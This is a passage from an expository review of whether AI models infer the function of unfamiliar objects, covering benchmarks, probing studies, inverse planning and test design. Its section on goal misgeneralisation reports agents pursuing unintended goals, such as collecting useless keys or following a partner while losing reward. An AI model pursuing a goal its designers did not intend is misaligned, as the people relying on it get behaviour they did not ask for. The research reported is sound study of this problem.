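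Zeng and colleagues also found that a rule could remain useful long after the model learned it. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-action route to a gem in a room with a different layout, and every step went as the program predicted.

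### Testing prediction, planning and change separately

An agent that wins a game may have learned only the parts of it that matter for winning. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore let people and AI models explore without a goal and tested them afterwards. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including a simulation of growing plants. Players can restart a world as often as they like before choosing to take one of three tests:

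- **Prediction:** the player watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden, then chooses which of six images belongs in the hidden part of the last frame.
- **Planning:** the player has to produce a given arrangement and can no longer restart.
- **Change detection:** one of the rules changes during play, and the player has to identify when this happened.

Change detection is like switching to tea with finer leaves, except that the player has to notice the change for themselves.

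The researchers recruited 517 people and tested five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three tests. But the comparison favoured people, because each model had one attempt per problem, while the human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by different people.

People and models also explored differently. About 12.5% of people's actions were restarts, and another 12.5% were deliberate or accidental waiting. Restarts and waiting together made up no more than 7% of any model's actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people often repeated much of what they had just done. This is a sensible way to experiment, because repeating a series of moves with one change shows what difference the change makes. Warrier and colleagues didn't test whether restarting more often would have helped the models.

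Some models also wrote in their reasoning that what they saw in the test contradicted a rule they had learned, but used the old rule anyway. Newer models may have overcome this, since matching human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 would be hard without revising wrong guesses.

### Practising with block towers

Knowledge gained by trial doesn't always work in other situations. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small multimodal model, on simulated towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the top block was off-centre and the model had to say how far to move it sideways to make the tower more stable. One copy learned by trial, getting a higher reward the closer it moved the block to the centre, and another learned from examples of the correct answer.

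After 10,000 training steps, both copies scored almost exactly 20 out of 20 on new pictures of the same kind. The researchers then put the block on the floor beside the tower. The model again had to say how far to move it sideways to reach the centre, but the distances were larger. Both copies scored slightly below zero.

Training on real-looking judgements didn't fully solve the problem. Copies that had learned to judge whether simulated towers were stable were right about 95% of the time on new simulated towers, but only about 60% of the time on photographs of real wooden ones, where guessing would be right about half the time. People did better than the models. Learning by trial and error had no reliable advantage over learning from examples.

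Some knowledge carried over between tasks. An older model that had practised moving blocks learned to judge stability in fewer additional steps than one that hadn't. But none of the models could reliably apply what it had learned to a new task straight away.

This is consistent with the high scores on ARC-AGI-3. The block-tower models were small and trained on a narrow task. They usually made one move per picture and received a reward that made similar answers more likely, but never saw the move's result. GPT-6 Astra can see what each action does, compare that with its guess and revise the guess within the same game. When the researchers showed a block-tower model the results of two earlier moves before it chose the next one, it learned that task well but still couldn't do the single-picture version. So seeing results isn't enough either, at least for a small model with this kind of training.

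### From grids to real objects

The best models can now work out what an unfamiliar object in a grid game does and use what they learn in later levels. They usually work it out in fewer actions than a typical successful person. Neither recall nor resemblance explains this well if the object's behaviour is new. This ability is good evidence that these models can build a world model in the predictive sense while they play.

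The objects are much simpler than real ones, however. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. If a marker turns a key blue once, it will do so every time under the same conditions. Someone trying out a mote spoon has to cope with leaves of different sizes and slight differences in how they dip the spoon each time. They also have to judge its weight and stiffness, which a coloured square doesn't have unless a programmer adds a rule for them.

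The design stance is also unusually helpful in a game. Somebody made each level and checked that people could solve it, so a player who finds a strange marker can reasonably assume that it does something useful. An object's effect in a game is also usually close to its purpose, because the designer put it there to help or hinder the player. Historians, by contrast, could not settle their argument about the mote spoon's bowl by dipping the spoon.

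Mistakes also do less harm in a game, where the player can often undo a move or restart the level. Putting a wax-handled spoon in a hot teapot would ruin the spoon, so a person has to predict what the heat will do before acting. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of prediction.

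## What is found inside the models

Schema makes a model write out its beliefs about a game as a program. Models don't normally do this, but researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the same information there.

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer until it produces an answer. Probing means training a simple classifier, the probe, to read some fact from the activations. To find out whether a vision model's activations contain information about holes, for example, researchers could show it 1,000 pictures of spoons, half of them pierced, and record the activations. They would train the probe on the activations from 800 pictures, leaving the model unchanged, and test it on those from the other 200. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and,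 in this case, classify the spoon as pierced if the total is high enough. If the probe gets 95% of the new pictures right, the activations contain information about holes in an easily readable form.

### Why presence doesn't show use

A model could encode the holes in a mote spoon and still answer "it strains tea" only because it recognised the museum's photograph. Belinkov (2021) makes the general objection in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can show that activations correlate with a property, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. Much of a probe's accuracy may also come from its own training rather than from the model's representations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which probes learned to predict, often with good accuracy, meaningless labels that the experimenters had assigned to words.

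Like a brain scan, a probe can detect information without showing whether it is used, but researchers can intervene in a neural network much more precisely than in a brain. In amnesic probing, they erase the information that the probe relies on, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until linear probes fail. If the model's answers stay the same, it probably wasn't using that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes activation patching, which inserts information instead. Researchers could copy the part of the activations that represents "pierced" from one picture into the activations for a solid spoon, then check whether the model now answers that the spoon strains tea.

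Probes and interventions can give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects in a picture. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the activations for the objects, but changing them affected the answer.

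*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in the language model Gemma 2, using a probe for whether statements are true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Interventions can also be unreliable. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates them by completeness, which is how thoroughly they change the target property, and selectivity, which is how little else they change. If most of the pierced objects in a model's training data were kitchen utensils, erasing "pierced" might also erase "kitchen utensil", and it would be hard to tell which erasure changed the model's answer.

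### Shapes and hands

*Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) looked for two kinds of information about affordances: geometric cues, about an object's parts and their shapes, and interaction cues, about where and how people handle it.

One study trained linear probes on six vision models to mark which parts of a tool allow each of seven actions. The models that had done best on an earlier test of three-dimensional perception also did best here. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions, improved clearly when the probe also received estimates of depth and surface direction. DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, gained little, presumably because its activations already contained most of this information. The sample of six models is small, and the probes show only that the information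 is present.

In a further test, the researchers took DINOv3's activations for a patch of a mug handle and looked for similar activations elsewhere. When the picture gave few clues to what the objects were, all ring-like shapes matched, whatever their material or colour. When whole objects were visible, rings that weren't part of a cup matched much less strongly. So DINOv3's information about shape is mixed with information about what kind of thing the object is. That could be a handicap with an unfamiliar object, whose parts may not belong to any kind the model has learned.

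To look for interaction cues, Zhang, Li and Zhang used Flux Kontext, an image-editing model. They gave it instructions such as "add a hand to hold the knife" and recorded its attention for the verb, which indicates how strongly the word "hold" influences each part of the picture. The attention concentrated on plausible places to touch, even when the model failed to draw the hand.

They then combined the two kinds of cue in a program that splits DINOv3's activations for an object into components that roughly correspond to parts. The program picks the component that best matches the verb's attention and merges the two into a map of where the action should happen. They tested it on objects from AGD20K, a collection of pictures with marked affordances, without training on any of its data. In the table, divergence measures how far the map is from the correct one, overlap measures how much the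 two maps share, and peak score measures how strongly the map highlights the right places.

| Method | Divergence (lower is better) | Overlap | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb attention alone | 1.825 | 0.271 | 1.050 |
| Verb attention and parts | 1.493 | 0.326 | 1.090 |
| Cross-View-AG, trained on pictures of people using objects | 1.787 | 0.285 | 0.829 |
| LOCATE, trained on similar pictures | 1.405 | 0.372 | 1.157 |

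Adding the parts helped on every measure, and the combination beat one of the two specially trained systems. But the researchers' program combined the two kinds of information, so the result doesn't show that any single model can do so. As in AFUN's tests, the objects were not strictly novel, because DINOv3 and Flux must have trained on many pictures of knives and cups.

### Organising objects by what they enable

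CLIP represents every picture and phrase as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* that such spaces mostly group objects by appearance, so a robot can recognise a cart without knowing that it can move the cart. Their system, A4D, retrains CLIP to arrange pictures by affordance, meaning the actions an object allows.

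For each affordance, A4D draws a line from the point for its opposite, *z*₀ ("not movable", say), to the point for the affordance itself, *z*₁. It then works out how far along this line a picture *z* falls:

λ = (*z* − *z*₀)·(*z*₁ − *z*₀) / |*z*₁ − *z*₀|²

In two dimensions, if *z*₀ is (0, 0), *z*₁ is (2, 0) and the picture is at (1.5, 1), then λ = 3/4. An object counts as movable if its λ is above one half. Training on labelled pictures moves movable objects towards *z*₁ and immovable ones towards *z*₀.

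The table shows how often three models gave the right yes-or-no answer.

| Test | CLIP, no extra training | A4D | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of object, familiar affordances | 48.1% | 94.2% | 78.9% |
| New kinds of object, familiar affordances | 59.4% | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| Familiar kinds of object, new affordances | 30.8% | 60.8% | 85.4% |
| New kinds of object, new affordances | 40.0% | 60.5% | 82.5% |

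A4D did well on kinds of object missing from its extra training, although CLIP had probably encountered most of them in its original training. It did badly on new affordances, which suggests that it learned what movable or stackable things tend to look like rather than a general model of what objects do. When Siva and colleagues left one affordance out of the extra training and later gave A4D 16 labelled examples of it, average accuracy on that affordance rose from about 70% to over 92%. Larger updates made A4D forget more of the affordances it had already learned.

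GPT-5.4's lead on new affordances may be less impressive than it looks. An older model, ViLT, got only 18% right on familiar objects with new affordances, so the opposite answers would have scored 82%. Perhaps most questions had the same correct answer.

The researchers created the space organised by function through training rather than finding it in CLIP. It shows that a network can store affordances this way, but provides little evidence about whether models do so without that training.

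### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make accurate predictions without learning the underlying laws. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network only fits patterns, as Kepler did, or learns laws like Newton's.

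Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future motion follows entirely from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

Vafa and colleagues studied how the model learns new tasks rather than probing its activations, because many different facts may be readable from the activations and a probe can't show which ones the model uses. They gave it 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples whose answers depended only on the state. A model that organises information by Newtonian state should extend each task in the same way to planets in similar states. This model often gave similar answers for very different states and different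 answers for similar ones.

They also trained it to predict gravitational force. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. After the new training, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance makes no difference. A simple method that received the true states yielded Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

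The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Their models nearly always predicted legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both, which is enough for predicting legal moves. Training on Othello games still helped a transformer learn to tell which colour had more pieces. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

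In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the models could use.

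In models given 100 past positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In models given only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian models made more accurate predictions, so choosing between the two kinds on accuracy would have meant picking the one from which the probe read the force less well.

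This is good evidence that the data format and the amount of history affect what a model learns, but weaker evidence that the second kind of model uses the force. A planet's acceleration is roughly its next position, minus twice its current one, plus its previous one, all divided by the square of the time step. If the activations contain all three positions, a linear probe can calculate the force from them even if the model never does.

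### Touch and movement in words

What someone can do with an object depends partly on their body, and language models have no body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The ratings included how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the hands or torso.

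For each model and type of rating, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for features such as pleasantness and size, but the same was true of only four of 24 comparisons for the senses and two of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4.

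GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with vision, including touch and how easy something is to picture. How strongly people associate a feature with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between features, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that training on images caused the improvement, but a general gain in ability wouldn't obviously favour visual features.

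These ratings are from early models, and newer ones do better. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on a similar task, and the best reached a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. Ratings are only indirect evidence about world models, because someone can know that people use spoons with their hands without knowing what a pierced spoon does to tea.

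Xu and colleagues studied only the models' answers, while Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two small Gemma 3 models, using a second network that separates activations into features. The models' sensory ratings were far from the human ones, but some internal features tracked the human ratings more closely. The researchers picked the best matches from many candidates, which inflates the correlations. When they held one sensory feature at a high level, a model listed 5.3% more sensory and motor properties for abstract words. The effect is small, but it shows that the feature can influence what the model writes.

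### What looking inside could settle

Suppose a multimodal model is shown a mote spoon and answers that it strains tea. Researchers could erase the information that identifies it as a mote spoon and leave the information about its holes. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't depend on recalling what a mote spoon is for. They could then restore the identity and edit the activations to represent a solid bowl instead of a pierced one. If the model now predicts that the tea will stay in the bowl with the leaves, it is using the holes to predict what happens. None of the studies above ran these tests, which would be like comparing patients who have lost their knowledge of familiar objects with patients who can no longer solve mechanical problems, except that researchers could cause both impairments in the same model and then reverse them.

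A similar experiment could show whether an agent uses a world model that an observer has extracted from its choices. Researchers would directly change the agent's internal estimate of how often one dip clears the cup, rather than telling it that the tea has finer leaves, and check whether all its answers shift to match the new estimate.

These experiments require access that outsiders often lack. Vafa and colleagues couldn't retrain the commercial language models they tried, and Chlapanis and colleagues looked inside only Gemma models, partly because suitable tools exist for few recent models. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, since a model may store the information in a form that the method misses. And researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, which is easy with planets, whose laws they already know. With an unfamiliar object, they would first have to work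 out which of its features matter.

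## Whether success predicts what an agent will do in a new situation

An examiner might establish, from an agent's answers or by looking inside it, that the agent can work out what a mote spoon does. The examiner still wouldn't know whether the agent will ever use one, because that depends partly on what the agent wants and on whether it thinks of the spoon when there are leaves in its tea.

### Predicting actions from goals and beliefs

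People usually predict what someone will do by assuming that the person will act sensibly. Dennett (1981) calls this the "intentional stance" in *True Believers*. The observer treats the person, animal or machine as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. In an earlier example from Dennett, a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that the mouse will go for the cheese without knowing how its brain works or what training it has had.

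The method works only if the observer knows enough about the agent's goals and information. Someone playing against a chess computer can't predict its move without knowing what it is trying to achieve, or if several moves are equally good. When a prediction fails, people first assume that the agent missed something or wanted something else, and only later doubt that it is rational. This makes it easy to explain almost any action afterwards, so a prediction made in advance is much better evidence.

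Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. They start with a planner, which has a goal and a model of the available actions, their effects and their costs. The planner usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here the value is how well the action serves the goal after subtracting its cost, and a higher β means a more reliable planner. The observer then runs the planner backwards with Bayes' rule to infer the goal from what the agent did:

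P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Now suppose a guest and a host have never seen a mote spoon, and both work out that its bowl strains leaves and its point clears spouts. They have a cup of tea full of leaves and a teapot with a blocked spout in front of them. The guest wants to drink the tea in the cup, and the host wants to pour some more. If the useful action is worth two points more to each of them than the other action, and β = 1, the guest will strain the cup with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, and the host will clear the spout with the same probability. So even though they would give an examiner identical answers about the spoon, they will probably use it differently.

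An observer who at first thinks the two goals equally likely, then sees someone strain a cup, should be 88% confident that this person wants to drink. If there is another cup full of leaves and the spout is still blocked, the chance that they strain again is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%.

If someone then solders the holes shut, the observer also needs to know what the guest understands about holes. A guest who understands them will look for another way to get the leaves out, while one who only remembers that "it strains tea" may dip the spoon anyway. The host can carry on clearing the spout. So knowing how well someone infers function helps predict how their behaviour will change when the object changes, provided the observer also knows their goal.

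A record of past behaviour is a poor substitute for this kind of model. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe note in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that a learned list of what an agent does in each situation doesn't carry over when the environment changes and the agent must adapt. In an experiment they describe, infants repeatedly saw a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the obstacle was no longer in the way, the infants looked longer if the circle still took the curved path than if it went straight, which suggests they expected it to take the shortest route to the same goal.

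Adults make similar predictions. In one of the 2009 experiments, 23 people watched an "alien" cross a grid to reach a marked goal. In some conditions it kept passing through the same unmarked point, even when this was a detour. People then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.96 with the predictions of a model that allowed for a stop on the way, and −0.03 with those of a model that allowed only for the final goal. But the researchers had drawn the aliens' paths themselves, so the experiment tested whether the model could predict people's expectations, not whether those expectations would be right about a real agent.

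These models also assume that the agent knows its whole environment, including what every action will do, so they can't represent a guest who hasn't worked out what the spoon's point is for. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, later inverse planning models infer beliefs as well as goals, so they could in principle represent such a guest. The LessWrong post *Grokking the intentional stance* adds that predicting behaviour in really new conditions requires further assumptions about how the agent works internally. Those assumptions are fairly safe for another person at a tea table, but much less safe for an AI model.

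### What an agent can do, notice and choose

Inferring an object's function is most relevant to what an agent *can* do with it, but doesn't fully determine that. Someone can choose the right tool and lack the skill to use it, like Goldenberg and Hagmann's patients with right brain damage. It's also possible to discover a tool's use by trial without being able to work it out in advance.

What an agent will *notice* is harder to predict from a test. An examiner who holds up a spoon and asks what it is for has already drawn attention to it, whereas a guest at tea would have to notice it unprompted. The stick-using chimpanzees in Uganda knew how to make sponges, but didn't make any to get the honey. Attention also depends on interests. Dennett's rule is to assume that an agent believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. His example is that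 he doesn't know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers in a room, although he could easily find out. So a guest who doesn't care about leaves might never look at the holes in the spoon.

Function inference is least useful for predicting what an agent will choose. It shows which means the agent might use if it had a particular goal. It can also rule out some plans, because a host who doesn't realise the spoon's point fits into a spout won't pick up the spoon to clear one.

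*Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) studied whether giving an AI model a role, such as chef, changes which uses of objects it notices. It originally concluded that more than 90% of a model's description of a scene depended on its role or task, but Farzulla withdrew that conclusion in September 2026. Of the 3,213 readable answers from one model, 363 were empty lists, mostly from the chef prompt, and the analysis had counted each as sharing no words with any other answer. Correcting this raised the average word overlap only from 0.095 to 0.121, on a scale from 0 to 1. A more serious problem was that the prompts asked for different things as well as assigning different roles.

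In a new experiment, Farzulla showed two small models 48 pictures and asked them to respond as an ordinary observer, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. Every prompt asked for three visible objects and one use for each. Farzulla also tried a second wording and a second random seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. The table shows the average difference between answers. Zero would mean no measured difference, and answers about different pictures scored about 0.86.

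| What changed between the answers | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |

For Qwen, changing the role made about as much difference as rewording the prompt. For LLaVA, it made less difference than changing the seed. Someone who knew only the role would therefore have had little idea which uses either model would report.

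The prompts included instructions not to invent objects to suit the role, and to give an ordinary use if no special one applied, which may have weakened the effect. Larger models may also follow roles more closely. Reported uses also don't show what an agent would do. In one of the older answers, a model in the role of a security professional gave "barrier" as the use of a dining table, but a robot running the same model might not push the table against a door.

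### When the ability carries over and the goal does not

An agent can remain capable in a new setting while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

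An observer could not have discovered this problem from the training mazes, because while keys were scarce, an agent that wanted keys would have acted almost the same as one that wanted open chests. In inverse planning terms, P(actions | goal) was about the same for both goals, so even a thousand training mazes would have barely changed the observer's opinion about which goal the agent had. A single maze with spare keys is much more informative. A test of whether the agent knew the key's function wouldn't have helped either, since both agents could correctly answer that a key opens chests.

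Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give other examples in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it was losing reward. It could still move and keep up with its partner as well as before.

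These agents were small and had learned from rewards in simple simulated worlds. A modern language model that receives its goal in words may be less likely to confuse keys with chests. But Shah and colleagues also describe a language model, Gopher, that learned from examples to ask for the values of unknown variables before doing a calculation. It then asked a needless question when no variables were unknown.

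### Whether scores forecast performance on new tasks

Even if an agent pursues the intended goal, its score on one test may poorly predict its performance on the next. Suppose two agents each attempt ten problems about draining liquids and ten about levering things open. The first solves every draining problem and no levering problems, and the second solves the five easiest of each kind. Both score 50%, but the first is much more likely to solve a difficult new draining problem.

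Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) try to recover this sort of information in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* by estimating an agent's separate abilities from how its successes and failures vary with the features of each task. They applied the method to 68 entrants in the AnimalAI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents attempt simulated versions of animal experiments, and to 30 artificial agents tested on whether they keep track of hidden objects.

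In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what each question demands on 18 scales, then used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly across 63 tasks. Their predictions were better than those of programs trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks. This is good evidence that researchers can forecast performance from test results if they break the results down by what each question requires.

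However, the forecasts depend on choosing the right scales. The block-tower models of Schulze Buschoff and colleagues were almost perfect at judging how far to move a block sideways, but scored below zero when the block started on the floor. Anyone who rated the two tasks as making the same demands would have predicted success at both. A task involving an unfamiliar object is particularly likely to make a demand that nobody thought to rate.

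One model's results can also help predict another's. *CogGym* (2026), which tests AI models on experiments that psychologists have run on people, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly succeeded and failed on the same experiments, with notable exceptions. If one leading model struggles with an experiment, another probably will too.

Predicting physical behaviour from answers to questions is harder. PaliGemma-3B, a small image-and-text model, scored only 4.6% on PhysToolBench, the picture test with the cracked plunger. Yet the robot policy π0, which is built on PaliGemma, can fold clothes and tidy a desk. Someone who judged the robot by PaliGemma's score would have greatly underestimated what it could do.

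This comparison is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because π0 is not the same model. Zhang and colleagues explain that its developers added a component that produces movements and then trained the combined model on robot data, so it may have learned to fold clothes from that training. Folding clothes also requires only the robot's grippers, so the robot's success is not evidence that it could choose a tool, let alone work out what an unfamiliar one is for.

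PaliGemma's score may also be a poor measure of its knowledge of tools. It got 7.9% of the Easy questions right and 10.1% of the harder questions about choosing between similar tools. If its main problem were a lack of this knowledge, it should have done better on the Easy questions. It may have been bad at answering in the required form, since its makers intended it mainly as a base for further training.

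Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic. PaliGemma seems to have very little of the common sense that developers often assume a robot policy inherits from its underlying model, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a modest amount of robot data can make up for this. Results from RoboBrain-2, a family of Qwen2.5-VL models trained further for robotics, give their view some support. The 7B version scored 34.9% on PhysToolBench, compared with 40.7% for the original model, and the 32B version scored about the same as its original. So training a model for robotics doesn't necessarily make it better at questions about tools, and a model that is bad at these questions can still become part of a capable robot.

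### Right once and right every time

An agent that can do something may still do it only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

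The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. All five could get 100% with retries, so their errors came more from inconsistency than from a lack of ability. The least consistent of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right consistently than when it was allowed retries.

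These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues used an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Only 16 of the 544 questions are about common sense and physical reasoning, so the exam also tests little physical inference. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This matters for unfamiliar objects because a model that miscounts steaming mugs could also fail to see that a spoon's bowl has holes.

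Small failure rates matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about an 89% chance of completing four steps without a mistake, but only a 54% chance of completing twenty. So an agent that understands every tool in a workshop could still fail at nearly half of its twenty-step jobs if it doesn't notice and correct its mistakes.

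Mistakes are often not independent, and they are easier to predict when an agent keeps making them on the same questions. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on satellite images, giving each model the same 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and had mixed results on 13. GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore a good guide to whether it will get the same question right the next time, and a much better guide than one answer from GPT-6 Luna.

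## How to build a test that recall cannot pass

An agent may answer consistently because it recalls the same label each time, so consistency doesn't show how it found the answer. To find out, an examiner needs objects and questions for which recall and resemblance lead to the wrong answer.

### Where to get the objects

Rare objects are easy to collect, but rarity doesn't prevent recall. For *UOUO*, Pi, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo list tools that manufacturing specialists use but most people have never heard of, then collected pictures of them through Google. So GPT-4-Turbo could name every object in the test, and pictures of them were already on the web. When shown a picture of four of the objects and asked which corner held a particular one, it was right 89.7% of the time.

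A program can generate shapes that have no names, like those in MEBench. Thai and colleagues gave the shapes different made-up names in each of three runs, so that a model couldn't benefit from any link it had learned between a shape and a word. But a model doesn't need a word for a hook to predict that it will catch on things. Some of the shapes also came from Thingi10K, a public collection of designs for 3D printing, so some may have been in a model's training data.

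A physics simulator can show what each shape does, but most random shapes do nothing useful, so someone has to select the ones that do. People will probably select shapes that remind them of tools, and a model could then guess what a shape does from its resemblance to a tool it already knows.

Drawing objects with an image generator is quicker, but the generator has learned from pictures of ordinary things. The "fully novel" objects of Tür and colleagues include a mushroom-shaped canopy with a spout and four legs, and a vase with a pinched waist and spines. A model's answer that the first one pours liquid may come only from recognising the spout. In another prompt, they asked the generator for tiny vent-like holes that suggest a release of pressure but do nothing. Such holes would be a good test of whether someone assumes that every feature has a purpose, but nobody can check from a picture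 whether the holes do anything.

Image generators also make mistakes when they alter objects. Tür and colleagues checked 100 of their more complicated edits and found 18 faulty, including some in which the generator removed one part and added another elsewhere. It had the most trouble with familiar objects, perhaps because it tended to restore their usual appearance. For example, an examiner who requests a corkscrew with a straight shaft may get an ordinary corkscrew.

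Building a real object avoids these problems, because the examiner can try it out and nobody has photographed it before. But the designer can still draw on familiar ideas. *VLMgineer* (2025) describes a system in which an AI model designs tools for jobs that a robot can't otherwise do, then improves the designs over several rounds. These tools could be good test objects, since each has already done a known job. However, the designs draw on what the model learned about existing tools, so a closely related model might find them easy to interpret. Testing a model from another company would be safer.

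Inventions first published after a model's training cutoff have the advantage of a real maker and a real purpose. However, the inventor may have filed a patent or shown a prototype years earlier. Developers also sometimes train a model further on newer data, and a model with web access can look the invention up. Even if none of this happens, a new kind of tin opener usually looks much like older kinds, so the model could still identify its function from recall.

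Altering one property of a familiar object makes recall a disadvantage. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of things like a three-legged chicken and an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered ones. In 76% of cases they gave the answer that would have been right for the usual version. The 76% figure is more useful than the 17%, because a model that simply couldn't count would make varied mistakes.

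Newer models have superseded those five, and now that the pictures are public, future models may learn about the fourth stripe from them. Counting stripes also has nothing to do with function. A test of function needs an alteration that changes what the object does, such as sealing the holes of a strainer. An examiner could reasonably use newly built objects to test whether a model can infer function without recall, use altered familiar ones to test whether it can do so when recall suggests the wrong answer, and report the two sets of results separately.

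### Removing the picture, the question or the name

A model may also find the answer in the wording of the question. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) removed the images from six well-known tests of visual understanding without telling the models. The four models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their usual scores on average. The study also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the images. On new questions from the same collection, this model beat both the leading models and human radiologists.

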